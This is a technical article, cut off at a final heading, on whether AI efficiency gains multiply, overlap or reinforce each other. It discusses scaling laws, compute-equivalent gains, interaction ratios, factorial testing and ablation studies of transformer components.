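# Whether AI efficiency improvements multiply or overlap

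## Efficiency improvements and the common unit for comparing them

An AI system's capability depends on how much computing power goes into it and how well its software uses that power. Researchers can measure computing power fairly easily by adding up the arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in a training run. Software progress is harder to measure because it comes from many separate changes. Some let a developer train an equally good model with fewer operations, others make a finished model more capable, and others only reduce the cost of running it. Forecasters who want a single figure usually express each change as a multiplier on computing power and then multiply these together. This is valid only if each change has the same multiplier when combined with the others as it has alone.

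### Four kinds of improvement

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces the base model. A pretraining improvement saves training compute. A typical example is rotary position encoding, a way of representing each token's position in a sequence. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested it in a small transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It improved training efficiency by a factor of 1.44 over the encoding in the original 2017 transformer, so reaching the same result took about 70% of the compute.

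Better text counts as a pretraining improvement too. OpenWebText, a 2019 collection, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes newer collections, such as UltraFineWeb, that are far larger and use much more sophisticated filters, including a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

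Post-training trains the base model further and mainly raises its capability. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions. People then compared pairs of the model's answers, a second model was trained to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning pushed the first model towards answers that the second scored highly. The resulting model followed instructions much better. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this took about 0.3% of the original training compute. Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning that trains models to reason at length before they answer.

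A scaffold is a program around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a division of labour. For example, Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) has a model write a candidate solution, test it, reflect on what went wrong and branch out to other candidates. This raises capability without changing the model, but it takes more computation to run. Davidson and colleagues estimate that LATS uses about 80 times as much computation on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

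Inference optimizations make a trained model cheaper or faster to run. When a transformer generates text, it keeps a record of every earlier token in memory. This record, called the key-value cache, grows large for long texts. Multi-query attention shrinks the cache by letting parallel parts of the network share one record. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives its training gain as 1x, meaning no gain. Its benefit is the memory it frees, which matters more as models grow.

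The boundaries between these kinds of improvement are blurry. Mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only a few parts of a large network for each token, are known as a way to run models cheaply, but Gundlach and colleagues also credit them with up to a 2x saving in training. FlashAttention speeds up a central calculation by reorganising how the chip moves data. It saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, so the saving doesn't show up in a FLOP count. A developer who makes a model cheaper to run can also spend the saving on longer reasoning or more attempts to get higher capability.

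### The shifted curve

To put such different changes on one scale, researchers start from a regularity in pretraining loss. Loss measures a model's average error in predicting text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over a test text, so lower is better. A loss of 3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, since e³ ≈ 20.

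Loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, and a fitted formula for that fall goes by the name of scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, build on a widely used one from 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Training compute C is roughly 6ND. If a developer always splits the budget between model size and data in the best way, the law reduces to a power of compute alone:

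L − E = a · C^(−b)

Gundlach and colleagues found b = 0.093 for a modern small transformer, so each doubling of compute cuts the removable loss by about 6%. The graph of removable loss against compute is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

If an improvement halves the compute needed for any given loss, the new curve is the old one with 2C in place of C, so the line keeps its slope and moves to the left. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave an example in dollars in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). If a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%, then after a 2x improvement the same results cost $5 million and $50 million.

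If two improvements each shift the line, by factors m₁ and m₂, and neither disturbs the other, then

log(L − E) = log a − b · (log C + log m₁ + log m₂)

Efficiency factors multiply the compute, so their logarithms add. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a 2x gain adds 0.30 and a 3x gain adds 0.48, for a total of 0.78, which is the logarithm of 6. This is why forecasters like to plot software progress on a logarithmic chart, where they can add the gains as distances.

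Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A 2026 newsletter post by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes it as the larger compute budget a developer in effect has once efficiency improves. Ho and colleagues, who supply the best-known historical figures, estimate that better pretraining methods improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion times. Measured in base-10 logarithms, pretraining methods contributed 4.3 and physical compute contributed 6, so by this measure hardware and spending account for a little under 60% of the growth.

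The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a single improvement is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. Davidson and colleagues set out the procedure for measuring it.

1. Train a model with compute C by the old method and record its performance.
2. Spend the same C with the improvement added and record the better performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would reach that better performance.
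4. Divide C′ by C.

In pretraining studies, "performance" usually means loss. In an example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), the old method needs three times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss, so the gain is 3x. Performance can also be a benchmark score, which allows post-training and scaffolds to be measured on the same scale. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with LATS beat plainly prompted GPT-4 on HumanEval. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues credited LATS with a CEG above 10, not counting its 80-fold running cost.

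The unit has other weaknesses that matter when people multiply gains. A CEG applies only to the task it was measured on. Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, gained more than 20x on arithmetic and factual questions but nothing on translation, although one of its tools was a translator. Multiplying a 20x gain in arithmetic by a 10x gain in programming gives 200x, which isn't the gain on any particular task. A CEG can also be huge merely because extra training does little for the benchmark. Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple trend to results on a mathematics test and got a gain of 1.2 million for one pair of methods. They took such figures as a sign that the trend was wrong.

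The definition is also ambiguous. The gain can be measured as how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one, as Davidson and colleagues do, or as how much less compute the new method needs to match the old one, as Gundlach and colleagues do. The two measures agree as long as the lines for the two methods are parallel. Otherwise, the gain varies with the level of compute, and anyone who quotes a figure should say at what level it holds.

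### The assumption that gains multiply

If method A makes training 2x more efficient and method B makes it 3x more efficient, people usually expect A and B together to make it 6x more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues call this the conventional theory and attribute it to Ho and colleagues and to Davidson and colleagues, though neither of those two papers claims quite that much.

Ho and colleagues did not measure innovations one by one and multiply the results. They fitted a trend to some 230 language models, in which the effective number of parameters grows exponentially with the calendar year Y:

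N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year and α′ the rate of progress; effective data has an equation of the same form. The paper's main model does not include individual innovations, so the trend requires no assumption about how they combine. Any overlap between them is already included in the total. The paper does multiply software progress by physical compute. It comes closest to the conventional theory when it estimates the transformer's gain at about 7x and divides log 7 by log 20,000 to conclude that the transformer supplied some 20% of the gains. This share makes sense only if the transformer's gain multiplies with all the others. However, the paper also warns that its method cannot reliably estimate the gains from specific innovations, and that gains may change with the amount of compute.

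Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining several methods aimed at the same task yields a gain well short of the product of their separate gains, which they say one might "naively expect". They reason informally that with many methods each worth 5x or 20x, the product would soon become absurdly large. They had little data to settle the matter, because few studies reported results for methods both singly and together. They do multiply gains for InstructGPT, combining more than 30x from fine-tuning with more than 130x from reinforcement learning to get more than 3,900x. This is more defensible than it looks, because the 130x compares the final model with one that had already been fine-tuned, so it already accounts for any overlap between the two steps. The product still assumes that each gain would hold at model sizes where nobody measured it.

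The assumption that gains multiply is more a habit than a stated theory, and even its critics use it. Gundlach and colleagues measured a joint gain of 7.9x at small scale for the changes they could test. They took rough figures for the rest from other work (2x for mixture-of-experts, 3x for better data, and 1.6x for how text is split into tokens) and multiplied everything to get 75.8x. Even this generous total is far below 22,000x.

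Amodei's essay describes the same habit at the companies that build the largest models. Amodei wrote that each of them regularly finds many "compute multipliers": often small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and occasionally very large ones of about 10x. Eight gains of 1.2x, if they multiply, come to 4.3x, close to the 4x a year that Amodei guessed for the movement of the whole curve. Amodei's account deserves some weight because the companies publish few of these results and Amodei sees Anthropic's. But Amodei doesn't list the discoveries, explain how the company tested them, or say whether a 1.2x gain keeps its size once a dozen others are in place. Amodei's multipliers are also broader than a CEG, since they include better use of the hardware.

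If five methods each give 2x when tested alone, their combined gain depends on how much they overlap. If they are independent, using all five gives 2⁵, or 32x. But if half of the training compute is wasted on duplicate text and all five methods are ways of avoiding duplicates, the first removes the waste, the other four add nothing, and the total is 2x. The separate test results are identical in both cases. The totals differ by a factor of 16, or four doublings, which is more than two and a half years of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues estimated (one doubling about every eight months). The difference also matters for forecasts of AI systems that improve AI software. These forecasts depend on the returns to software research, r, defined as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If one doubling of effort had produced all five methods,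 r would be 5 in the first case and 1 in the second, and in the standard model progress feeds on itself only when r is above 1.

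## What it means for gains to multiply, overlap or reinforce each other

### Gains measured one on top of another

In one sense, efficiency gains always multiply. Suppose a developer replaces training method M₀ with M₁, and later M₁ with M₂. Gundlach and colleagues treat a compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, since it can vary with the level of compute. If the first gain is f, M₁ needs only C/f(C) to match what M₀ does with compute C. If the second gain is g, M₂ needs only C/g(C) to match what M₁ does with C.

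1. M₀ with compute C performs as well as M₁ with C/f(C).
2. M₁ with C/f(C) performs as well as M₂ with that amount divided by g(C/f(C)).

The total gain at compute C is therefore f(C) · g(C/f(C)). This follows from the definition, so it holds for any three methods, even if their parts work poorly together. The only mistake to avoid is evaluating g at C instead of C/f(C). For example, if f is 2 and C is 10²⁰ FLOP, g must be evaluated at 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If g is 3 at 10²⁰ FLOP but 2.5 at 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the total gain is 5x, not 6x.

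The identity is little help in forecasting, because g is the gain from the second change with the first already in place. Forecasters usually have a figure for the second change from some other system and have to assume that it carries over, which it sometimes doesn't. Adam, a popular rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training, saves compute in transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that the builders of most leading LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers displaced, used other rules.

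### Adding in and taking out

Take two changes, P and Q, and measure everything against the old system that has neither. Let G_P be the gain from adding P alone, G_Q the gain from adding Q alone, and G_PQ the gain from adding both. Their interaction is the ratio

I = G_PQ / (G_P · G_Q)

The gains multiply if I is 1, overlap if it is below 1, and reinforce each other if it is above 1. Medical researchers use the same measure when they test two treatments in one trial. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines interaction on the multiplicative scale as the risk ratio for both treatments together, divided by the product of the risk ratios for each alone.

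Many experimenters work in the other direction. They start from the new system, remove one part, and see how much efficiency they lose. The taking-out gain of P is G_PQ/G_Q, since removing P leaves a system with only Q. Multiplying the two taking-out gains gives

(G_PQ / G_Q) · (G_PQ / G_P) = I · G_PQ

while the product of the adding-in gains is G_PQ / I. The interaction appears upside down. When two changes reinforce each other, the adding-in product is too low and the taking-out product too high. When they overlap, it is the other way round.

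| | Each alone | Both together | Adding-in product | Taking-out product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 1.1x | 2x | 1.21x | 3.31x |
| No interaction | 1.41x | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| Overlap | 1.8x | 2x | 3.24x | 1.23x |

In the first row, neither part helps much without the other, so removing either one loses nearly the whole 2x. An experimenter who multiplies the two losses gets 3.3x, which is more than the true total of 2x, and may conclude that the parts overlap. In the last row, either part alone gives most of the 2x, so removing one loses only 11% and both look unimportant.

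The reversal is exact for two changes but can fail for three or more. Suppose three changes each give 2x alone, any two of them still give 2x, and all three give 4x. The adding-in product is 8x. Removing any one change takes the system from 4x down to 2x, so the taking-out product is also 8x, and both products are twice the true total. In the pretraining evidence, Gundlach and colleagues call four changes "sub-multiplicative" because their taking-out gains multiply to 3.55x while their joint gain is 1.33x. That pattern would prove reinforcement if there were only two changes, but with four it only suggests it. Only adding-in tests could show overlap in the sense used here.

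Few studies test an improvement both by adding it to a baseline and by removing it from the full combination. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) did both for an agent that learns to play simple video games. Rainbow combines an older agent, DQN, with six later improvements. The study added each improvement to DQN and removed each from Rainbow, trying several learning rates every time. One improvement has the agent predict a whole distribution of future rewards instead of their average. Adding it alone made DQN worse in Acrobot and Freeway, while removing it from Rainbow helped in two other games, MountainCar and Seaquest. The agent with all six improvements was still the best overall. These results are game scores, not compute gains, but they show that a single figure poorly describes an improvement's effect.

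### A case in which gains multiply exactly

The scaling law of the previous section contains a case where each gain carries over perfectly. Suppose one change makes each parameter as useful as a parameters of the old kind, and another makes each training token as useful as b old tokens. The law becomes

L = E + A/(aN)^α + B/(bD)^β, with C = 6ND

If N′ = aN and D′ = bD, then 6N′D′ = ab · 6ND = abC. Choosing the best N and D for a budget C is therefore the same problem as choosing the best N′ and D′ under the old method with a budget of abC, so the lowest achievable loss is the same. The first change alone (b = 1) gives a gain of a, the second alone (a = 1) gives a gain of b, and the two together give a gain of ab at every level of compute.

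The result doesn't depend on the constants, which are uncertain. In the original 2022 fit, β was 0.285. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, gets 0.45 from reconstructed data when it includes five outlying experiments.

Ho and colleagues rely on this structure when they add the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data to get the growth rate of effective compute. They can estimate the product ab much more precisely than either factor. Neither growth rate is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself, but when one estimate comes out high, the other comes out low, so the combined rate is clearly positive.

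The developer does have to choose N and D again. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, doubling parameter efficiency means the best model has 32% fewer parameters and is trained on 46% more tokens. Suppose a researcher instead keeps N and D fixed at the best values for the old system. A tenfold gain in parameter efficiency then looks like 6.25x, because the model is now too large for its data. A tenfold gain in data efficiency looks like 7.14x. With both gains, the imbalances nearly cancel and the joint gain is about 98x, while the product of the separate figures is only 45x. The researcher would conclude that the two changes strongly reinforce each other, when in fact they are independent.

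Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a similar result with three terms. They argue that details of architecture and data alter the coefficients of the scaling law and leave its exponents alone:

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here m is the network's width, ℓ is its number of layers, and L₀ takes the place of E. Once the developer has chosen the best shape and size, the removable loss falls as C^(−1/6), with a coefficient proportional to c_m^(1/3) · c_ℓ^(1/6) · c_D^(1/2). A 10% cut in the width coefficient is then equivalent to having 1.23x the compute, the same cut in the depth coefficient to 1.11x, and in the data coefficient to 1.37x. All three cuts together are equivalent to 1.88x, the product of the separate gains. The gains multiply in compute even though the three terms add in the loss, because the developer can move the budget towards whatever has become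 the weakest part.

In both derivations, each change affects a different part of the formula. If two changes both make parameters more useful, the law doesn't imply that the combined a is the product of the two separate values. Liu and Gore also omit interactions between the terms, treating them as small corrections, so they assume this kind of independence without testing it.

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) tests whether effects multiply for one family of changes. Developers can save memory and time by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, but this reduces quality. The study lowers the precision of three things during training: the parameters, the intermediate results called activations, and the key-value cache. It models the loss in quality from each by varying one at a time, then fits again on runs that lower several at once. A formula in which each reduction shrinks the effective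 number of parameters by an independent factor describes the results well. The three effects multiply even though they all act on the same quantity, so changes that share a target don't necessarily overlap.

### Why the unit matters

Whether two changes interact can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose two changes each lower the loss by a fixed amount, and together they lower it by the sum of those amounts. They are independent when measured in loss, but they reinforce each other when measured in compute.

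To prove this, write the removable loss of the old method as R = K · C^(−s), where K is a constant. (The exponent s was called b in the previous section; b now stands for data efficiency.) Let the first change remove a fraction x of R, and the second a fraction y. To get the first result, the old method would need m₁ times the compute, where m₁^(−s) = 1 − x. So

m₁ = (1 − x)^(−1/s) and m₂ = (1 − y)^(−1/s)

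If the loss reductions add, both changes together leave 1 − x − y of the removable loss, and

m₁₂ = (1 − x − y)^(−1/s)

The product m₁m₂ is (1 − x − y + xy)^(−1/s). Since xy is positive, the product corresponds to a slightly higher loss than the two changes reach together. Reaching a higher loss takes less compute, so m₁₂ is larger than m₁m₂.

When two cuts in removable loss add, the combined compute gain is larger than the product of the separate gains. The difference is slight for small cuts. With s = 0.093, the exponent Gundlach and colleagues found, a 6% cut is equivalent to 1.95x the compute, and two such cuts that add are equivalent to 3.95x, compared with a product of 3.78x. The difference is much larger for large cuts. A 20% cut is equivalent to 11x the compute, and two that add are equivalent to 243x, twice the product of 121x. This happens because the old method needs a larger multiple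 of compute to match each further cut of the same size, and the same is true for any curve with that property.

Gains that multiply perfectly in compute can also look like overlap on a loss chart. If two such changes each cut reducible loss by 20%, together they leave 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of it. The second change removes only 16 percentage points, although it would remove 20 alone. Ho and colleagues build multiplication into their estimate of the transformer's gain by modelling it as a proportional cut in reducible loss. They find that transformers typically lower reducible loss by 4.6%, and convert this to a gain of about 7x. If they had modelled it as a fixed subtraction, it would have interacted with every other improvement.

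*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes a problem well known in epidemiology: if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. For AI, compute multipliers are the natural choice for calculating a total in effective compute. The claim that gains multiply is then a claim about compute, so evidence measured in loss, benchmark points or seconds must first be converted to compute multipliers.

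Engineers face the same choice when they speed up finished models. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) examines models that control robots from camera images and instructions. It measures the running time with no optimization (T₀), with each of two optimizations alone (T₁ and T₂), and with both (T₁₂). It then compares T₁₂ with two predictions. The first is T₁ · (T₂/T₀), which assumes the second optimization always saves the same percentage. This is the usual multiplication of gains. The second is T₁ − (T₀ − T₂), which assumes it always saves the same number of milliseconds. The second prediction is lower whenever both optimizations save time, so a measured time between the two counts as reinforcement by the first standard and as overlap by the second.

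### Where overlap and reinforcement come from

Two changes truly overlap when they remove the same waste, which may be less obvious than duplicate text. For example, two optimizers might both correct the same imbalance in how fast parts of a network learn. Once one has done so, the other has little left to fix.

A performance ceiling can make unrelated changes overlap. If 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that answers correctly cannot score above 95%. Suppose two changes each lift a model from 80% to 95%, and the old method would need ten times the compute to get there. Each change alone is then a 10x gain, and the two together are also a 10x gain, not the 100x that multiplying them would give. At a target of 88%, the same changes might multiply perfectly. If the old method levels off below the target, the gain is undefined, because no amount of compute would reach the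 target. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem in their one-at-a-time tests by comparing models at a loss that every version could reach.

Improvements reinforce each other when they depend on each other. *From high-level inference algorithms to efficient code* (2018) reports an extreme case from a compiler that turns statistical models into fast programs. One of its optimizations rewrites sums over data as histograms. Another, loop-invariant code motion, finds calculations that a loop repeats without change and moves them outside the loop. Each gives a speedup of less than 2x alone, but together they give 100x, presumably because the rewriting creates repeated calculations that the other step can then move. Multiplying the speedups from adding each optimization alone gives less than 4x. Removing either one from the pair makes the program more than 50x slower, so multiplying those two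 effects gives more than 2,500x. Both products are far from the actual 100x. This is ordinary software on one benchmark, and a gain of this kind would be surprising in language-model training, but it shows that the error from multiplying individual gains has no natural limit in either direction.

### What a proper test needs

To learn how several changes combine, a researcher has to build a system for every combination, which statisticians call a full factorial experiment. Two changes require four systems: the old one, one with each change alone, and one with both. Each further change doubles the number, so k changes require 2^k systems, or 1,024 for ten changes.

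Such tests are rare because they take so much computing time. Obando-Ceron and Castro estimate that training Rainbow five times on each of 57 Atari games took about 34,200 GPU-hours, not counting tuning. Adding and removing its six components one at a time requires 14 agents, and testing every combination requires 64. At 34,200 GPU-hours per agent, all 64 would take about 2.2 million GPU-hours.

Researchers need to test far fewer systems if they assume that only pairs of changes interact. For ten changes, they need 56: the original system, ten with a single change and 45 with a pair. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this assumption for hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a developer fixes before training. On several benchmarks, it finds interactions among larger groups of settings, but single settings and small groups explain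 most of the improvement. Whether the same is true of new architectures or training methods is unknown. Testing only pairs would fail in the example of three changes that give 2x in pairs and 4x together.

Each combination also needs its own tuning, because the best settings for one system can be poor for another. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven optimizers for language-model pretraining, each tuned separately. Lion worked best with a weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) of about 0.6, while AdamW, the standard choice, worked best at about 0.1. The baseline needs tuning too. Many earlier papers compared new optimizers with AdamW running at a learning rate taken from GPT-3, and changing that rate alone made AdamW training up to 2x faster. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative sped up training by more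 than 1.4x, though the inventors of these optimizers had often claimed 2x.

Poor tuning of the baseline can make independent changes look as if they overlap. Suppose two new methods each give a 1.2x gain and their gains multiply. Their inventors choose good learning rates for the new methods but compare them with an old system that wastes half its compute because its learning rate is bad. Each method then appears to give a 2.4x gain. Multiplying these gives 5.76x, which counts the benefit of fixing the learning rate twice. The real joint improvement over the badly tuned system is 2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or 2.88x.

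### Why a running list of records is not enough

Developers often report progress as a list in which each entry adds one change to everything above it. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives such a list for work at Meta to shorten compilation, the step that turns model code into efficient instructions before training starts. Five successive changes reduced compilation time from 2,050 seconds to 1,944, 1,721, 700, 542 and 254. The gains are 1.05x, 1.13x, 2.46x, 1.29x and 2.13x, and they multiply to 8.07x, which is 2,050 divided by 254.

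The gains must multiply to the total because each is the ratio of one entry's time to the next, so the intermediate times cancel. This chain identity would hold even if every change depended on the one before. The last change probably did depend on the previous one. It stores compiled results for reuse, and the previous change fixed a fault that gave identical programs different labels in storage. Without that fix, the stored results would often have been impossible to find, and the 2.13x gain would presumably have been smaller.

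Ding and colleagues make the same point about another of their lists, whose savings in minutes add up exactly. They write that a cumulative sequence "cannot show that the techniques are independent", because its entries depend on the order of the changes. Two of their changes show why the order matters. Before training, the system had to fetch its first data and then compile the model. The first change let these steps run at the same time, and the second made compilation faster.

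Suppose fetching data takes 4 minutes and compiling then takes 10, for a total of 14. One change runs the two steps side by side, and a second cuts compilation to 3 minutes. If the side-by-side change comes first, the total falls to 10 minutes and then to 4, so the listed gains are 1.4x and 2.5x. In the opposite order, the total falls to 7 minutes and then to 4, so the listed gains are 2x and 1.75x. The product is 3.5x either way. Testing whether the changes reinforce each other requires measuring both gains from the same start, which gives 1.4x and 2x, with a product of 2.8x. The combined gain of 3.5x is larger, so the changes reinforce each other as multipliers, although their separate savings of 4 and 7 minutes add up to more than the 10 minutes they save together.

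### Dividing the credit

When changes interact, how much each one contributes depends on the order in which they are added. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each change its average contribution across all possible orders. Wever and colleagues list four conditions and note that only this rule satisfies all four: the shares add up to the total; changes that contribute equally get equal shares; a change that never affects the result gets nothing; and if two measures of success are added together, each change's shares are added too.

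For compute gains, it makes sense to divide the logarithm of the total gain. With two changes, the Shapley share of each is then the square root of its adding-in gain times its taking-out gain. In the example with the 14-minute start, the share is √(1.4 × 1.75), or 1.57x, for running the steps side by side and √(2 × 2.5), or 2.24x, for faster compilation. These shares multiply to the total gain of 3.5x.

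Shapley values are fairer than taking-out gains when parts can replace one another. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) considers two parts that do the same essential job, only one of which is needed. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so the taking-out method gives both no credit, while Shapley values give them equal credit. Shapley values require the full factorial experiment, however, because they average over every combination of parts.

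However, Shapley values don't help predict the gain from a new combination. If two parts each give 1.1x alone and 2x together, each gets a share of √2, or about 1.41x. Each gets the same share if the parts give 1.8x alone and 2x together, so the shares don't distinguish strong reinforcement from strong overlap. To distinguish the two cases, Wever and colleagues compute separate interaction terms, which are positive for synergy and negative for redundancy. For two changes and logarithmic gains, this term is log I.

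The choice of unit also affects how much credit each source of improvement gets. Ho and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3. They attribute 81% to larger models and datasets and 19% to using them more efficiently. Their estimates for 2014 to 2023 attribute a little over 40% of the growth in the logarithm of effective compute to software. The two results differ partly in the periods they cover, but also because the Shapley analysis divides the fall in perplexity (e^L, where L is the loss).

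## Pretraining improvements tested one at a time and together

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer and changed four of its components back to older designs, first one at a time and then all together. They measured a joint gain of 1.33x, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55x. This gap is the most direct experimental evidence against multiplying gains, but its size depends on how the joint effect is measured, and in other experiments the joint gain is much closer to the product of the separate gains.

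### Four components of a small transformer

The separate tests used a model with 3.6 million parameters, less than a thirtieth of the size of the smallest GPT-2.

| Component | Modern version | Older version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Position encoding | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44x |
| Place of normalization | Before attention | After attention | 1.87x |
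| Type of normalization | RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09x |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine decay | Inverse-square-root decay | Under 1.05x |

An activation function is a formula that lets a network represent more than straight-line relationships. Normalization rescales the network's intermediate results to keep them in a steady range, and the schedule sets how the learning rate changes during training. The paper measured the two normalization changes separately but counts them as one component, so its prediction already assumes that moving the normalization and changing its type have independent effects. The first four gains in the table multiply to 3.43x, so a gain of about 3% from the schedule would account for the predicted 3.55x.

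All these gains are measured at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered model could reach. At that loss, a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. A small transformer reaches it with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the test covers only a very early stage of learning.

Gundlach and colleagues call the model with all the older components the Retro Transformer. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7x, but the joint test gave 7.9x. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from the earlier gap between 3.55x and 1.33x. The prediction is the 3.55x multiplied by about 6.1x for moving from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, and the joint result is the 1.33x multiplied by about 5.9x for the same move.

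### Fitted curves and single runs

A footnote in the paper reports a comparison in which the gap is much smaller. The team got the 1.33x joint gain by training the modern and Retro transformers at a range of sizes, fitting a scaling law to each design, and comparing the two fitted lines at a loss of 5.3. They measured the gains from separate components on individual models, without fitting scaling laws. When they also used individual training curves for the complete designs, the joint gain was 2.7x. On this more consistent comparison, multiplying the separate gains overstates the joint gain by a factor of 1.3, while the fitted lines suggest it overstates it by a factor of 2.7.

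Both methods have weaknesses. For the fitted lines, the team tried eight learning rates for each design at each of 11 sizes. But the fits use only results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, about ten times the compute at which the transformers reach a loss of 5.3. The 1.33x therefore comes from extending both lines below the data, and a small error in either slope would change it. For the component tests, the team started with only three learning rates and tried more only if the default was not the best. If an altered model was still poorly tuned, the component it lacked would look more valuable than it was, and the prediction of 3.55x would be too high.

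The choice of method also decides how much credit the transformer itself gets.

| | LSTM to Retro | Retro to modern | LSTM to modern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted lines | 5.9x | 1.33x | 7.9x |
| Single training curves | 2.2x | 2.7x | 5.9x |

Measured with fitted lines, most of the progress comes from the move to the transformer and very little from later refinements, but measured with single curves, the later refinements account for slightly more than half of the progress on a logarithmic scale. The paper's conclusion that such refinements contributed little at small scale therefore depends partly on the use of fitted lines.

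Whichever figure is right, these gains were measured by taking components out, so a product larger than the total suggests that the components depend on one another, not that they do the same job. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this explanation with an analogy. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine might run worse than the Model T did, because the engine doesn't suit the rest of the car. Measuring the value of modern engines this way would overestimate it, and the same would be true of every other part.

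It is possible to work out roughly how strong the dependence would have to be. Suppose that components interact only in pairs. Each interaction then enters the joint gain once. It enters the taking-out product twice, because removing either member of the pair loses it, and it does not enter the adding-in product at all. It follows that

adding-in product × taking-out product = (joint gain)²

If the joint gain is 1.33x, the adding-in product is 1.33²/3.55, or 0.50x, which would mean that adding these components one at a time to the old transformer makes it worse on balance. If the joint gain is 2.7x, the product is 2.05x, which is easier to believe because rotary encoding, at least, clearly helped when other researchers added it to a plain model.

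### Three components added to a plain model

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained a plain GPT-2-style model for 50,000 steps on OpenWebText and recorded its final loss. They then added LayerNorm, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, first separately and then all together, and counted how many steps each new model took to reach the same loss. A model that needed 25,000 steps would have a gain of 2x. They ran these tests on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

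| | 50M parameters | 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention alone | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| LayerNorm alone | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding alone | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Product of the three | 3.65x | 1.92x |
| All three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The joint gain is about 5% below the product in the smaller model and 6% below it in the larger one. Since these are adding-in gains, the shortfall would count as a slight overlap, but it is probably too small to be meaningful. FlashAttention saves time, not training steps, so its 6% gain in the smaller model roughly indicates the noise in these measurements. Leaving out FlashAttention's gain lowers the product for that model to 3.43x, slightly below the joint gain.

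Sanderson and colleagues interpret the strong joint result as a sign of "cooperative effects" between the components, and suggest that their separate estimates may understate progress. Their figures don't support this, because the joint gain is no larger than the product of the separate gains. They also didn't test the components in pairs, so an overlap between two components could be hiding reinforcement between two others.

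The results for the larger model deserve less weight. In the same series of tests, a model with sparse attention, which uses only some of the earlier tokens, finished with a loss of 3.418, better than the plain model's 3.542. Yet the paper reports its gain as 0.964x. By the paper's own formula, a model that reaches the target before the end must score at least 1. The larger model's result also depends on the unit, because the three components overlap slightly when measured in compute but reinforce each other when measured in loss. Separately they reduce loss by 0.010, 0.044 and 0.144, a total of 0.198, but together they reduce it by 0.255.

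The contrast between the two studies should not be attributed entirely to one removing components and the other adding them. Rotary encoding is the only component that both tested against its absence or an older encoding in otherwise similar designs. Its gain was 1.44x when Gundlach and colleagues removed it, and 1.87x and 1.35x when Sanderson and colleagues added it. Gundlach and colleagues expect this gain to depend on text length, and they trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. The studies also differ in the other components they tested. The largest single gain in the test by Gundlach and colleagues came from moving the normalization, which Sanderson and colleagues did not try. It is quite possible that LayerNorm and rotary encoding are nearly independent while the placement of normalization affects how well everything else works.

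### An agent that keeps what works

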